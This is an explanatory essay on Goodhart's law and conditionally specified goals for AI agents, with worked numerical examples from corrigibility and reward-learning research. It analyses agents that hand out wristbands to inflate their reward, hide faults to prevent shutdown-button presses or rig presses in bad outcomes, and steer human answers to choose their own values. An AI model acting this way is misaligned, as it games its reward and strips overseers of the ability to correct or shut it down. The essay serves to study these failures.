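# Goodhart's Law and Agents That Make the World Fit Their Target Condition

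## Goals that apply only in some worlds

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart had monetary policy in mind, but researchers now apply the idea to schools, police forces and artificial agents, including agents whose goals apply only under certain conditions. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that earns reward at a concert bar for serving drinks to customers with wristbands. It also controls the wristbands at the door, and it starts handing them out to everybody.

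A *world* is one complete way things could go, including everything the agent does. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far. A *utility function* assigns a number to every world, and the *expected utility* of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the policy makes each world. If a policy leads to a world with utility 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to a world with utility 0, its expected utility is 3. A *maximiser* is an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

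A *condition* is a statement, such as "the customer has a wristband", that is true in exactly the worlds where a goal applies. These worlds form the *slice*, written $S$.

### Two readings of an instruction

Someone who says "bring about C" wants C to be true, so anything that makes C true counts as progress. "Given C, do well" means that the speaker wants good conduct if C holds, but doesn't care whether it does. People blur the two in ordinary speech, but this rarely causes trouble between them because the listener usually knows which one the speaker meant.

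"Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a request for a result, and warming a cold room achieves it. A thermostat, though, follows a conditional rule, which is to switch on the heating if the reading is below 20. The rule is harmless because the thermostat doesn't compare policies, so it won't make the room colder in order to do more heating. A maximiser that earns a point for every minute it spends heating a room below 20 degrees would have a reason to open a window and keep the room cold.

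Nobody hears "If there is a fire, put it out" as a request for fires, but turning it into a score can reward an agent for starting them. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for each day it puts out a fire, and 0 for a day when a fire burns on or there is no fire. If fires break out on one day in a hundred, an agent that puts out every one averages 0.1 points a day, while an agent that lights a fire each morning and then puts it out averages 10.

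A maximiser told to do well if condition C holds can act as though it had also been told to bring about C, even when it understands the instruction correctly. For example, a firefighting agent benefits from arson if it is able to start fires and its designer gave an extinguished fire a higher value than no fire at all.

### The score of a conditional goal

A *conditional goal* scores worlds inside the slice by what happens there and gives all other worlds one fixed value:

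$$U(w) = \begin{cases} u(w) & \text{if } w \in S \\ c & \text{if } w \notin S \end{cases}$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke use a looser definition of a reward conditional on an event. The reward must match a given reward function in every complete history where the event happens, but its values in other histories can be anything. A designer still has to choose those values, and a constant looks like a neutral choice.

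Write $p = P(S \mid \pi)$ for the probability that the condition holds under the policy, and $m = E[u \mid S, \pi]$ for the average utility in the worlds where it does. With probability $p$ the agent ends up inside the slice and gets $m$ on average; with probability $1 - p$ it ends up outside and gets $c$. Therefore

$$E[U \mid \pi] = pm + (1-p)c = c + p(m - c).$$

(If $p$ is zero, $m$ has no meaning and the score is just $c$.)

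When $c = 0$, a pushy policy can score higher than a careful one. Suppose the careful policy leaves the condition alone, so that $p = 0.3$, and performs well when it holds, with $m = 10$. Its score is 3. The pushy policy works to make the condition hold, which raises $p$ to 0.9 but lowers $m$ to 8. Its score is 7.2, more than twice as high, even though it is worse by the designer's intended standard of good conduct when the condition holds.

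This formula covers both readings of the instruction. If $u$ is 1 throughout the slice and $c$ is 0, the score is $p$, which corresponds to "bring about C". If $p$ is held constant at any value above zero, the best policy is the one with the highest $m$, which corresponds to "given C, do well". When the policy affects both $p$ and $m$, a maximiser will give up some of one to get more of the other.

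The result therefore depends on whether the agent can change $p$. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event *unriggable* if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, at every point in its history. Otherwise the event is *riggable*. They prove that when the condition is unriggable, an agent with a constant reward outside the slice behaves exactly like an agent that is certain the condition will hold. For example, if an agent's reward takes the same constant value whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, even if it knows the coin is fair, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. In such cases the designer gets the reading she wanted, whatever the value of $c$.

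When the condition is riggable, the value of $c$ can change which policy scores best. The careful and pushy policies tie at 7.9 when $c = 7$. The pushy policy wins below that value and the careful one wins above it. At $c = 12$, the agent does better outside the slice than inside it under either policy, so a policy that stops the condition from ever holding scores 12, beating the careful policy's 11.4 and the pushy policy's 8.4. The designer's choice of $c$ therefore determines how much the agent gains from making the condition true, even if the designer chose zero because it seemed neutral.

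The same thing happens with the fire. Raising the value of a day without a fire to 10 removes the agent's incentive to start one. But if water damage lowers the value of an extinguished fire to 9, the agent gains by preventing fires, perhaps by locking everyone out of the building. Some prevention might be welcome, but it isn't what "if there is a fire, put it out" meant.

### Three routes to a higher score

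The most direct way to exploit the formula is to change $p$. When $m$ is greater than $c$, raising $p$ by 0.01 adds $0.01(m - c)$ to the score. The agent with the open window and the arsonist both raise $p$. When $m$ is less than $c$, the agent gains by making the condition false.

An agent can also raise $m$ without improving any outcome. Since $m$ is an average over the worlds where the condition holds, it rises if cases that would have gone badly drop out. The slice, as a set of worlds, stays the same, but the agent changes which cases end up in it. Suppose that $c = 0$ and that the condition holds with probability 0.6, split evenly between customers worth 10 and troublesome customers worth −10. Then $m$ and the score are both 0. If the robot takes the wristbands back from the troublesome customers, $p$ falls to 0.3, $m$ rises to 10 and the score rises to 3, though no customer gets better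 service. This differs from making the condition true, because the condition has become less probable.

The remaining route is to pass the test for the condition without meeting the condition itself. Designers can seldom write "the customer is an adult" directly into a goal, so they use something a machine can check, such as a wrist strap or a sensor reading. The slice the agent works with is then the set of worlds that pass the test. Some of these are *look-alike worlds*, which pass without being what the designer meant. For example, a heating agent with the goal of a 20-degree room could hold a lamp to the sensor. In the formula, this appears as another rise in $p$ or $m$. The arithmetic is right, but the mistake is in what $S$ stands for, so the score doesn't reveal it.

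Real cases can mix the routes. When the robot gives a wristband to a sixteen-year-old, it makes the stated condition true, but it also means that a wristband is no longer a sign of being an adult.

### Goodhart's law

In each of these cases the agent breaks a relationship that held well enough before anyone optimised. Economists saw the same pattern in the 1970s, when central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for a quantity they could steer to do it. As Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a measure of the amount of money in the economy) that had until then kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could account for part of that, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for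 the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any pattern economists find in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The economist Robert Lucas supplied more of a mechanism in the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour in response to changes in how they are controlled. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this and is somewhat broader, because authorities that have set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may adjust their own behaviour, or look away while others manipulate the result. This means that the party doing the controlling can also break the pattern, and a lone maximiser is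 such a party.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell probably described the problem before Goodhart did. He warned that the more weight an indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The warning appears in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats Campbell's and Goodhart's discoveries as independent and dates Campbell's earlier.

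The wording most people know came later still, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her essay *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about audit in British universities rather than the money supply. She drew on Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), which has the blunter version "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

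Strathern's "target" is the number people aim for. Below, the *target* is what the designer wants, and the *proxy* is what someone measures or rewards in its place. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect in roughly these terms, as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse, and distinguishes four kinds by mechanism.

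The score $c + p(m - c)$ is a proxy in this sense. The target is good conduct in the cases where the condition comes about on its own. A higher score means better conduct as long as the test is sound and the agent has no influence over which cases those are. Each route removes part of that guarantee, and each has a human counterpart.

In the story of the cobra bounty, people make the condition true. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story but express doubt that it happened. In it, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them. The bounty applied only where there was a cobra to kill, so people could earn more by breeding more cobras.

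Campbell's own example of the police fits the sorting of cases. *Campbell's Law* reports that judging a force by the proportion of crimes it solves leads officers not to record some complaints, or to delay recording them until they have solved them. Suppose a force receives 100 complaints and solves 40. If it leaves 50 of the unsolved ones off the books, its rate rises from 40% to 80% without its catching anyone new. A clearance rate is an average over recorded crimes, just as $m$ is an average over the slice. It is more exposed than a conditional goal with $c = 0$, because the force is not penalized for shrinking the number of cases that count.

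An agent can pass a test without achieving what the test is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters her students' grades. The grades rise, but the students have learned nothing more, and the grades become less informative to anyone who reads them later.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word for some of what happens under pressure. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to recent attempts to separate the cases where optimising a proxy still helps the intended goal from those where it does harm. Goodhart himself returned to the question with Christopher Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). In their model, a statistician fits a linear prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it. The people it will assess then alter their own data to get a higher prediction, at some loss to themselves.

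Suppose one characteristic has positive weight $\beta$ in the formula, and altering it by an amount $a$ lowers a person's payoff by $\tfrac{k}{2}a^2$. The person gains $\beta a$ in predicted outcome, so the best choice is $a = \beta/k$, and the prediction comes out too high by $\beta^2/k$. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = 4$, everyone alters the characteristic by 0.5 and every prediction is 1 too high. The bias grows with the square of the weight because people distort a characteristic more when the formula gives it more weight.

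Because the error is the same for everyone, the statistician can subtract it from the formula's constant term, and the predictions are then as good as they were on unmanipulated data. This only works because she knows what manipulation costs, and in Hennessy and Goodhart's model it doesn't stop people from altering their data. They no longer gain anything overall by doing so, but anyone who stopped would get a prediction that is too low.

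## Making the condition true

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke give enough numbers to calculate what the robot at the concert bar gains by controlling the wristbands. Half the customers are adults and half are too young to drink. The robot judges their age by appearance, which is right two times in three. At the door it can give a customer a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which always shows whether the customer is an adult. Humans then check a random 1% of customers. If the robot gave a wristband to a minor or refused one to an adult, the human corrects the mistake and the robot is penalized. Later the same robot works at the bar and decides whether to serve the customer.

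The robot has a separate reward for each job:

$$R_{\text{door}} = -I_{\text{ID}} - I_{\text{penalty}}, \qquad R_{\text{bar}} = I_{\text{drink}}\,(2I_{\text{wristband}} - 1)$$

Each $I$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. At the door, the robot loses 1 for asking for ID and 1 for a mistake that a human catches. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a customer with a wristband, loses 1 for serving a customer without one, and gets 0 for serving nobody.

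A customer who looks under age has a one-in-three chance of being an adult. If the robot gives her a wristband, there is a $\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = \tfrac{2}{300}$ chance that a human finds she is a minor, takes the wristband away and penalises the robot. In the other 298 cases out of 300, the robot sells her a drink. If the robot refuses her, there is a 1 in 300 chance that a human finds she is an adult. The human then penalises the robot but gives her a wristband, and the robot earns the 1 back by serving her. Asking for ID loses the robot 1 and leads to a sale one time in three.

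| Action at the door | Door reward | Bar reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | −0.007 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Refuse | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | −1 | 0.333 | −0.667 |

With the door reward alone, the robot does best to refuse a wristband to a customer who looks underage. For a customer who looks adult, the two small penalties are swapped, and it does best to give one. The robot therefore sorts people by their looks and never asks for ID, as its designers wanted. The bar reward also works at the bar, where a robot that maximises it serves exactly those customers who have wristbands. The rewards fail when one robot does both jobs for their sum, because it then gives everyone a wristband.

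The table shows that the bar reward causes the problem. A robot with only that reward would also hand out wristbands if it worked at the door. The door reward discourages this, but only by 1/300, which is small compared with the reward from a likely sale.

The robot that gives everyone a wristband averages 0.99 over all customers, while one that goes by looks averages 149/300, or about 0.497. In the formula $c + p(m - c)$, the best the robot can do at the bar is $m = 1$ for customers with a wristband and $c = 0$ for those without, so nearly all the gain comes from raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.995. The share of customers who are minors with a drink triples, from 16.5% to 49.5%.

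If humans check a fraction $r$ of customers, giving a wristband to someone who looks under age is worth $1 - \tfrac{4}{3}r$ to the robot, and refusing is still worth 0. Closer supervision would therefore make refusing the better option only if humans checked more than three customers in four. If they kept checking 1% and raised the penalty instead, the penalty would have to exceed 249 times the reward for a drink before the robot started asking these customers for ID. Armstrong and O'Rourke's repairs keep the same checks and change the event that the bar reward depends on.

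### A shutdown button

The wristband robot's incentive is always to make its condition true, but an agent with a shutdown button can have an incentive either to cause a press or to prevent one. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that should do its normal work unless its programmers press the button, and should shut down if they do. The term "corrigibility" means an agent's willingness to tolerate or assist correction by its makers. In the paper's model, the agent acts once, learns whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Its utility function has one part for each case and assigns a fixed value to shutting down after a press.

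The agent will shut down after a button press as long as the payoff for shutting down is higher than the payoff for carrying on. The exact size of the shutdown payoff matters only before the press, while the agent can still affect what the programmers do.

Suppose normal work is worth 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.4 if the agent leaves them alone. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1, perhaps by hiding a fault, or raise it to 0.7. Either manipulation reduces the value of its normal work by 1.

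| Payoff after a press | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **6.8** | **8.3** | 4.1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| 12 | **10.8** | 9.3 | **11.1** |

When the payoff is 2, leaving the button alone gives $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2 = 6.8$ and preventing a press gives $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 2 = 8.3$, so the agent tries to prevent a press. It accepts worse results at work to keep working, but when the payoff is 12, it accepts worse results to be shut down.

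Soares and colleagues prove that this is general. Take any action that makes normal work less valuable but lowers the chance of a press. By their Theorem 1, there is a threshold below which the payoff is so low that the agent prefers this action to leaving the button alone. By Theorem 2, any costly action that raises the chance of a press has a threshold too, and the agent prefers the action once the payoff is above it. Write $v$ for the value of normal work, $\chi$ for the cost of manipulation, $q$ for the chance that nobody presses the button if the agent does nothing, and $\delta$ for the change in that chance. Comparing the expected utilities gives the two thresholds:

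$$v - \chi - \frac{q\chi}{\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad v - \chi + \frac{q\chi}{\delta}.$$

With the numbers above, the limits are $9 - 2 = 7$ and $9 + 2 = 11$, so the agent leaves the button alone for any payoff in between. If manipulation lowered the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.7 and 10.1. As an agent gets better at manipulation, its designers therefore have to set the payoff more precisely.

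An agent with too high a payoff for being shut down may be more dangerous than one that merely wants to switch itself off. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it can do harm until the programmers press it.

Equal payoffs remove the incentive to push the probability $p$ in either direction. When $m = c$, $p$ drops out of the formula $c + p(m - c)$, so manipulation would only leave the agent worse off. For this reason, Soares and colleagues suggest setting the shutdown payoff to the most the agent could get from normal work.

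A fixed payoff can fail because $v$ changes. In the example, the safe range runs from $v - 3$ to $v + 1$, so a payoff of 10 works only while the agent values normal work at between 9 and 13. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that wins the lottery. If its normal work is now worth 20, leaving the button alone gives 16 and preventing a press gives 18.1. If its prospects fall to 4, leaving the button alone gives 6.4 and causing a press gives 7.9. The designers may not know the right starting value when they build the agent. Utility indifference is meant to keep the two sides equal by adjusting the payoff as expectations change, but it creates other problems.

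A more obvious remedy is to penalise the agent for interfering with the button. This raises $\chi$ only for the kinds of interference that the designer thought to list. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to search for unusual ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It is also hard to decide what belongs on the list. An agent might put extra effort into making sure that new software obeys shutdown commands, and this might reassure the programmers so that they don't press the button. That effort lowers the chance of a press, but there is nothing wrong with it.

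The result doesn't depend on the details of this model. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a similar result in 2024 from six assumptions about an agent's preferences. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his theorem, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers some prospect it expects without a press to some prospect it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has manipulated the button. The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that did care about manipulation, but its designers would again have to define manipulation.

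*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes from Thornley's work that some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

### Goals that depend on an answer

Designers who can't write down what they want may build an agent that asks. Its goal then has the form "if the human says X, pursue X", so the condition is something a person says. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the danger with a case borrowed from Eddie Izzard's "cake or death" sketch. An agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to value. It can also ask a human first, and the answer settles which one is right.

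In the naive version, the agent judges everything by its current values, which are half cake and half death. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it rates at 1.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one cake, which it rates at 0.5, or hearing "death" and causing three deaths. Asking is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1$, which is less than 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

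A designer can correct this design mistake by making the agent judge each world by the values that are right in that world. A cake then counts in full if the human has said "cake". Asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, so the agent asks.

But suppose the agent can already tell that the human will say "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves its values evenly split between cake and death, so three deaths are still worth 1.5, and the agent stays silent and causes them. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would lead to a value of 3 rather than 1.5, so it would give up anything less than 1.5 to hear the answer. In both cases, the agent steers its learning in a direction it can predict.

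Learning about facts shouldn't work this way. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's forecast will convince her that it is going to rain ought to be convinced today. More generally, the average of the beliefs a person might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, should equal the belief she has now. Armstrong asks the same of values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Writing $C(u)$ for the claim that $u$ is the correct utility function, the rule for every action $a$ is

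$$E\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

An agent that obeys this rule and knows the human will say "cake" already values only cake, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

Armstrong then shows that the rule isn't strong enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy thing or one of a hard thing, but learns whether cake or death is the easy one only just before it acts. It also knows that if it asks which is right, the human will say "the right one is the hard one". If it doesn't ask, it makes three of the easy thing, worth 1.5 because its values are split evenly between cake and death. If it asks, it makes one of the hard thing, worth 1. Cake and death are symmetrical here, so the agent still expects to give each a probability of one half. The rule holds, but the agent avoids asking. Armstrong's stronger rule requires the equation to hold given any fact. For example, if death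 turns out to be easy, the agent must believe that cake is right even if it hasn't asked.

A reader's comment on the online post *Learning values versus indifference* argues that the agent manipulates people only because it takes what they say as the truth about its values, when it should take it as evidence. An agent that learns right and wrong from button presses will press the button itself if it thinks the presses *are* right and wrong. If it understands that morality is only one of several causes of a press, it learns nothing about morality from pressing the button itself. The commenter concedes that nobody knows how to write down the model of the world that such an agent would need.

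Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), turn this difference into definitions. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world fix the goal and the agent only discovers it. The process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the goal the agent expects to end up with. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, the child learns something by asking either one. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask.

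Suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whatever the goal turns out to be. By the banker's standard, asking her then scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. By the doctor's standard, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking her is worse by both standards, but the child still does it, because it leads to a score of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a score of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, the goals it leads to can be replaced with others, leaving the rest of the process unchanged, so that the best policy does make one.

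They also trained agents on a small grid using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action leads to. Money lay one step from the start, and a stethoscope lay one step the other way. The rewards were again 10 and 1, and each step reduced the total by 0.1. If an agent hadn't asked either parent, its goal was half banker and half doctor.

In one run, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent learned to go straight for the money without asking, scoring 4.9 under its split goal. By the doctor's standard it earned −0.1, and it could have earned 0.9 by picking up the stethoscope. In another run, the mother would have said "banker" and the father "doctor". The agent learned to walk to the mother and back before taking the money, for a score of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned a banker 9.9, but the agent didn't fully count as a banker until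 the mother had said so. These results check the theory in a tiny world whose flawed learning rule the researchers wrote themselves. They don't show how often larger systems would behave this way.

Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Imagine an agent that plays chess on a side decided by a coin toss and gets a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, without changing which side it will play. The chance of ending up with either reward is one half whatever the agent does, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one.

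### A test for the incentive

The wristband, the button and the parent's answer have a common structure, which a *causal influence diagram* makes visible. This is a drawing of a decision problem with a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility and a node for each other variable that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that a diagram with a single decision $D$ allows an incentive to control a variable $X$ if and only if it contains a path along the arrows of the form

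$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

They define the incentive by asking what would happen if the decision could affect $X$ and nothing else. Suppose the robot's rule at the bar is fixed, so the door is its only decision, and it gives a wristband to the customer who looks under age. If everything then followed as before, including any penalty, except that she arrived at the bar with whatever she would have had on her wrist had the robot refused, the robot's expected reward would drop from 0.987 to about zero. The decision was producing its reward through the wristband, so the robot has an incentive to control the wristband.

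For the shutdown button, the path runs from the agent's first action to the button press, and then to the agent's utility. *Human Control* (2023) draws this path in more detail, with separate nodes for the human's command, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. The separate nodes can represent cases where the agent obeys but can no longer shut everything down, for instance because it has created other agents that won't stop.

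Both halves of the path matter: the agent's decision must affect the variable, and the variable must affect what the agent is trying to achieve. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, considered only whether the agent would benefit from controlling a variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no means of doing so. They give the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She has an incentive to control attendance, because her decision affects it. Illness among the students also affects their results, but she has no incentive to control it because her decision can't change it.

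The test can also reveal an incentive that is easy to miss. The 2019 paper considers a system that answers questions and gets a reward when its answer proves correct. People read the answer and act on it, so there is a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy and so make the answer correct.

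If the diagram has no path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, but a path means only that some set of numbers would produce an incentive. The shutdown agent has the same diagram whether its payoff is 2, 10 or 12, yet it prevents a press in one case, leaves the button alone in another and causes a press in the third. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram also doesn't show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

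A designer who leaves an arrow out of the diagram may conclude that an incentive is impossible when it isn't. The 2019 paper mentions that a player of *Super Mario* can make the game run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves. A diagram of the game as its makers understood it would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score.

An incentive also doesn't establish what a particular agent is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes between whether the best policies would benefit from control over a variable and why an agent chose the policy it has. A badly trained agent may never discover an incentive that exists. An agent may also affect something by accident, with no incentive to do so, as when a heating agent dries out the houseplants. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, treats such side effects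 separately.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

The cobra bounty may be a legend, but something very similar happened in Hanoi, as the historian Michael Vann describes in *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* (2003). In 1902 the French colonial authorities, worried about plague, offered residents a bounty for killing rats. People only had to hand in the tail to collect it.

Officials soon saw live rats without tails. People were passing the test without killing rats, by cutting off their tails and letting them go so they could breed more. Inspectors also found people on the edge of the city raising rats to kill. The authorities gave up the bounty.

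## Sorting outcomes so that only the good ones count

An agent has a reason to make its condition true or false only if it expects a different utility in the two cases, so the natural fix is to add utility that cancels the difference. Armstrong (2010) proposed this in *Utility indifference* for an AI whose overseer can destroy it with a detonator. Ordinarily, such an AI would have to take control of the detonator before misbehaving. Armstrong argued that if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, because that makes its plan simpler.

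### Paying the difference

Soares and colleagues adapt the idea to the shutdown button. Let the condition be that nobody presses the button, so that the slice $S$ contains the worlds without a press. Write $u$ for the utility of normal work, $s$ for the utility function that rewards shutting down, and $a$ for the agent's first action. The agent's goal is then

$$U = \begin{cases} u & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ s + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

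with the compensation

$$f(a) = E[u \mid S, a] - E[s \mid \text{not } S, a].$$

The first term is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from normal work if there were no press, so the agent gains nothing by preventing one. The second term subtracts what the agent expects to get for shutting down, so the agent gains nothing by causing a press.

Because $f$ doesn't depend on the second action, it adds the same number to every option after a press and doesn't change which option is best. The agent therefore does whatever $s$ ranks highest, which is to shut down. This means the definition isn't circular, even though $f$ depends on what the agent will do after a press, and that depends on $U$, which contains $f$.

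To find the agent's score, take the two cases separately. Without a press, it expects $E[u \mid S, a]$. After a press, it expects

$$E[s \mid \text{not } S, a] + f(a) = E[u \mid S, a],$$

because the two terms in $s$ cancel. Both cases are worth the same, so if $p$ is the probability that nobody presses the button,

$$E[U \mid a] = p\,E[u \mid S, a] + (1-p)\,E[u \mid S, a] = E[u \mid S, a].$$

The compensation sets $c$ equal to $m$ for every action, so the formula $c + p(m - c)$ reduces to $m$ and no longer depends on the probability $p$.

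In the earlier example, normal work was worth 10, shutting down was worth 2, and interfering with the button made normal work worth 1 less. The compensation is now 8 if the agent leaves the button alone, so the agent expects 10 with or without a press. If it interferes, it expects 9 either way. If a lottery win raises the value of normal work to 20, the compensation for leaving the button alone rises to 18, and the agent still has no reason to interfere. This removes the payoff thresholds that made the fixed payoff delicate.

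The agent chooses its first action exactly as it would if it wanted only $u$ and were certain nobody would press the button, so it ignores anything that matters only after a press. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that leaving out the code that halts the machines on a shutdown command saves the agent some work, worth 0.1, but makes a shutdown worth −1,000 instead of 2. The compensation rises from 8 to 1,010.1, and the agent expects 10.1 instead of 10, so it leaves the code out. *Human Control* proves that utility indifference can produce an agent that obeys shutdown commands, but the proof assumes that the agent's earlier actions never leave it unable to obey, and that being cautious never lowers its utility.

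### The coin and the arm

The agent is now indifferent to how likely a button press is, but it can still use the button to change $m$. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent watches a coin toss where heads is worth 10 under its normal goal and tails is worth 0. It can either just watch or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin, so half of the worlds without a press are heads worlds:

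$$E[u \mid S, \text{watch}] = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5.$$

If it builds the arm, tails always leads to a press, and only heads worlds are left in the slice:

$$E[u \mid S, \text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10.$$

So the agent builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time. When the coin lands tails, the agent shuts down and receives a bonus equal to the average value of the worlds without a press. Those are now all heads worlds, so the agent rates the tails world at 10 as well.

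The agent can also gain by removing an arm. If somebody has already built one that presses the button on heads, the slice contains only tails worlds, and the agent can raise its score from 0 to 5 by taking the arm away. Similarly, if the programmers tend to shut the agent down after something it considers very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency. An agent that can't reach the button could commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that the programmers press the button.

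### A lottery ticket that always wins

The same example works with a lottery ticket in place of the coin. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the ticket costs 1, and the agent has a one in ten million chance of winning, which would bring its total to 1,000. Buying the ticket without doing anything else is worth about 9.0001, so the agent doesn't buy it. But suppose the agent can also build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Then the button stays unpressed only in worlds where the ticket wins, so the agent's score is 1,000.

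Write $w$ for the chance of winning and $G$ for the agent's utility if it wins. With the device in place, the probability of no press is also $w$, so

$$E[u \mid S, a] = \frac{wG}{w} = G.$$

The odds cancel, so the agent would be just as eager to buy the ticket at one in a billion, even though it would almost certainly end up switched off. The formula breaks down only when $w$ is zero, where it divides zero by zero. Armstrong had warned that an agent would run into this error if it became certain that the case used to set its compensation wouldn't occur.

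The cancellation needs a device that almost never fails. If the device fails to press the button for one losing ticket in a thousand, losing worlds outnumber winning ones in the slice by about 10,000 to 1. The agent's score then falls to about 9.1, less than it gets by not buying a ticket. With these numbers, the gamble scores better than not buying a ticket only if the device fails for fewer than about one losing ticket in 10,000. A less likely win requires a more reliable device, though the agent has a strong reason to build one.

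### Why the average rises

With both the arm and the lottery device, the agent raises the average by removing the bad cases, not by making a good outcome more likely. The robot that takes wristbands back from troublesome customers does the same.

Suppose the slice has probability $p$ and average utility $m$, and the agent takes out a case with probability $r$ and utility $x$. The new average is

$$\frac{pm - rx}{p - r} = m + \frac{r(m - x)}{p - r},$$

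which is higher than $m$ whenever $x$ is below $m$. For the coin, if nobody else would press the button, $p = 1$, $m = 5$, $r = 0.5$ and $x = 0$, and the new average is $5 + 2.5/0.5 = 10$.

An agent with a fixed payoff $c$ outside the slice can sort outcomes too. Removing the same case changes its score by $r(c - x)$, so it gains by removing cases worth less than $c$ and then has no reason to continue. Compensation removes this stopping point because each time the agent removes a worse-than-average case, the average and the compensation both rise, and more of the remaining cases fall below the new average. The agent can continue until only the best case is left, so Soares and colleagues expect that it might take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

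Like the police force that leaves unsolved crimes off the books, the compensated agent loses nothing when fewer cases count.

### Managing the news

Philosophers had already encountered this kind of reasoning in a dispute about rational choice. *Evidential decision theory* ranks an action by the average utility of the worlds in which the agent performs it, so an action is good if performing it would be good news. *Causal decision theory* ranks an action by what it would bring about. The two rankings differ when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose a gene makes people both fond of coffee and prone to heart disease, but coffee itself is harmless. On the simplest evidential view, a person who doesn't know whether she has the gene has a reason to refuse a cup, because drinking it would be evidence that she does, even though refusing wouldn't lower her risk of heart disease.

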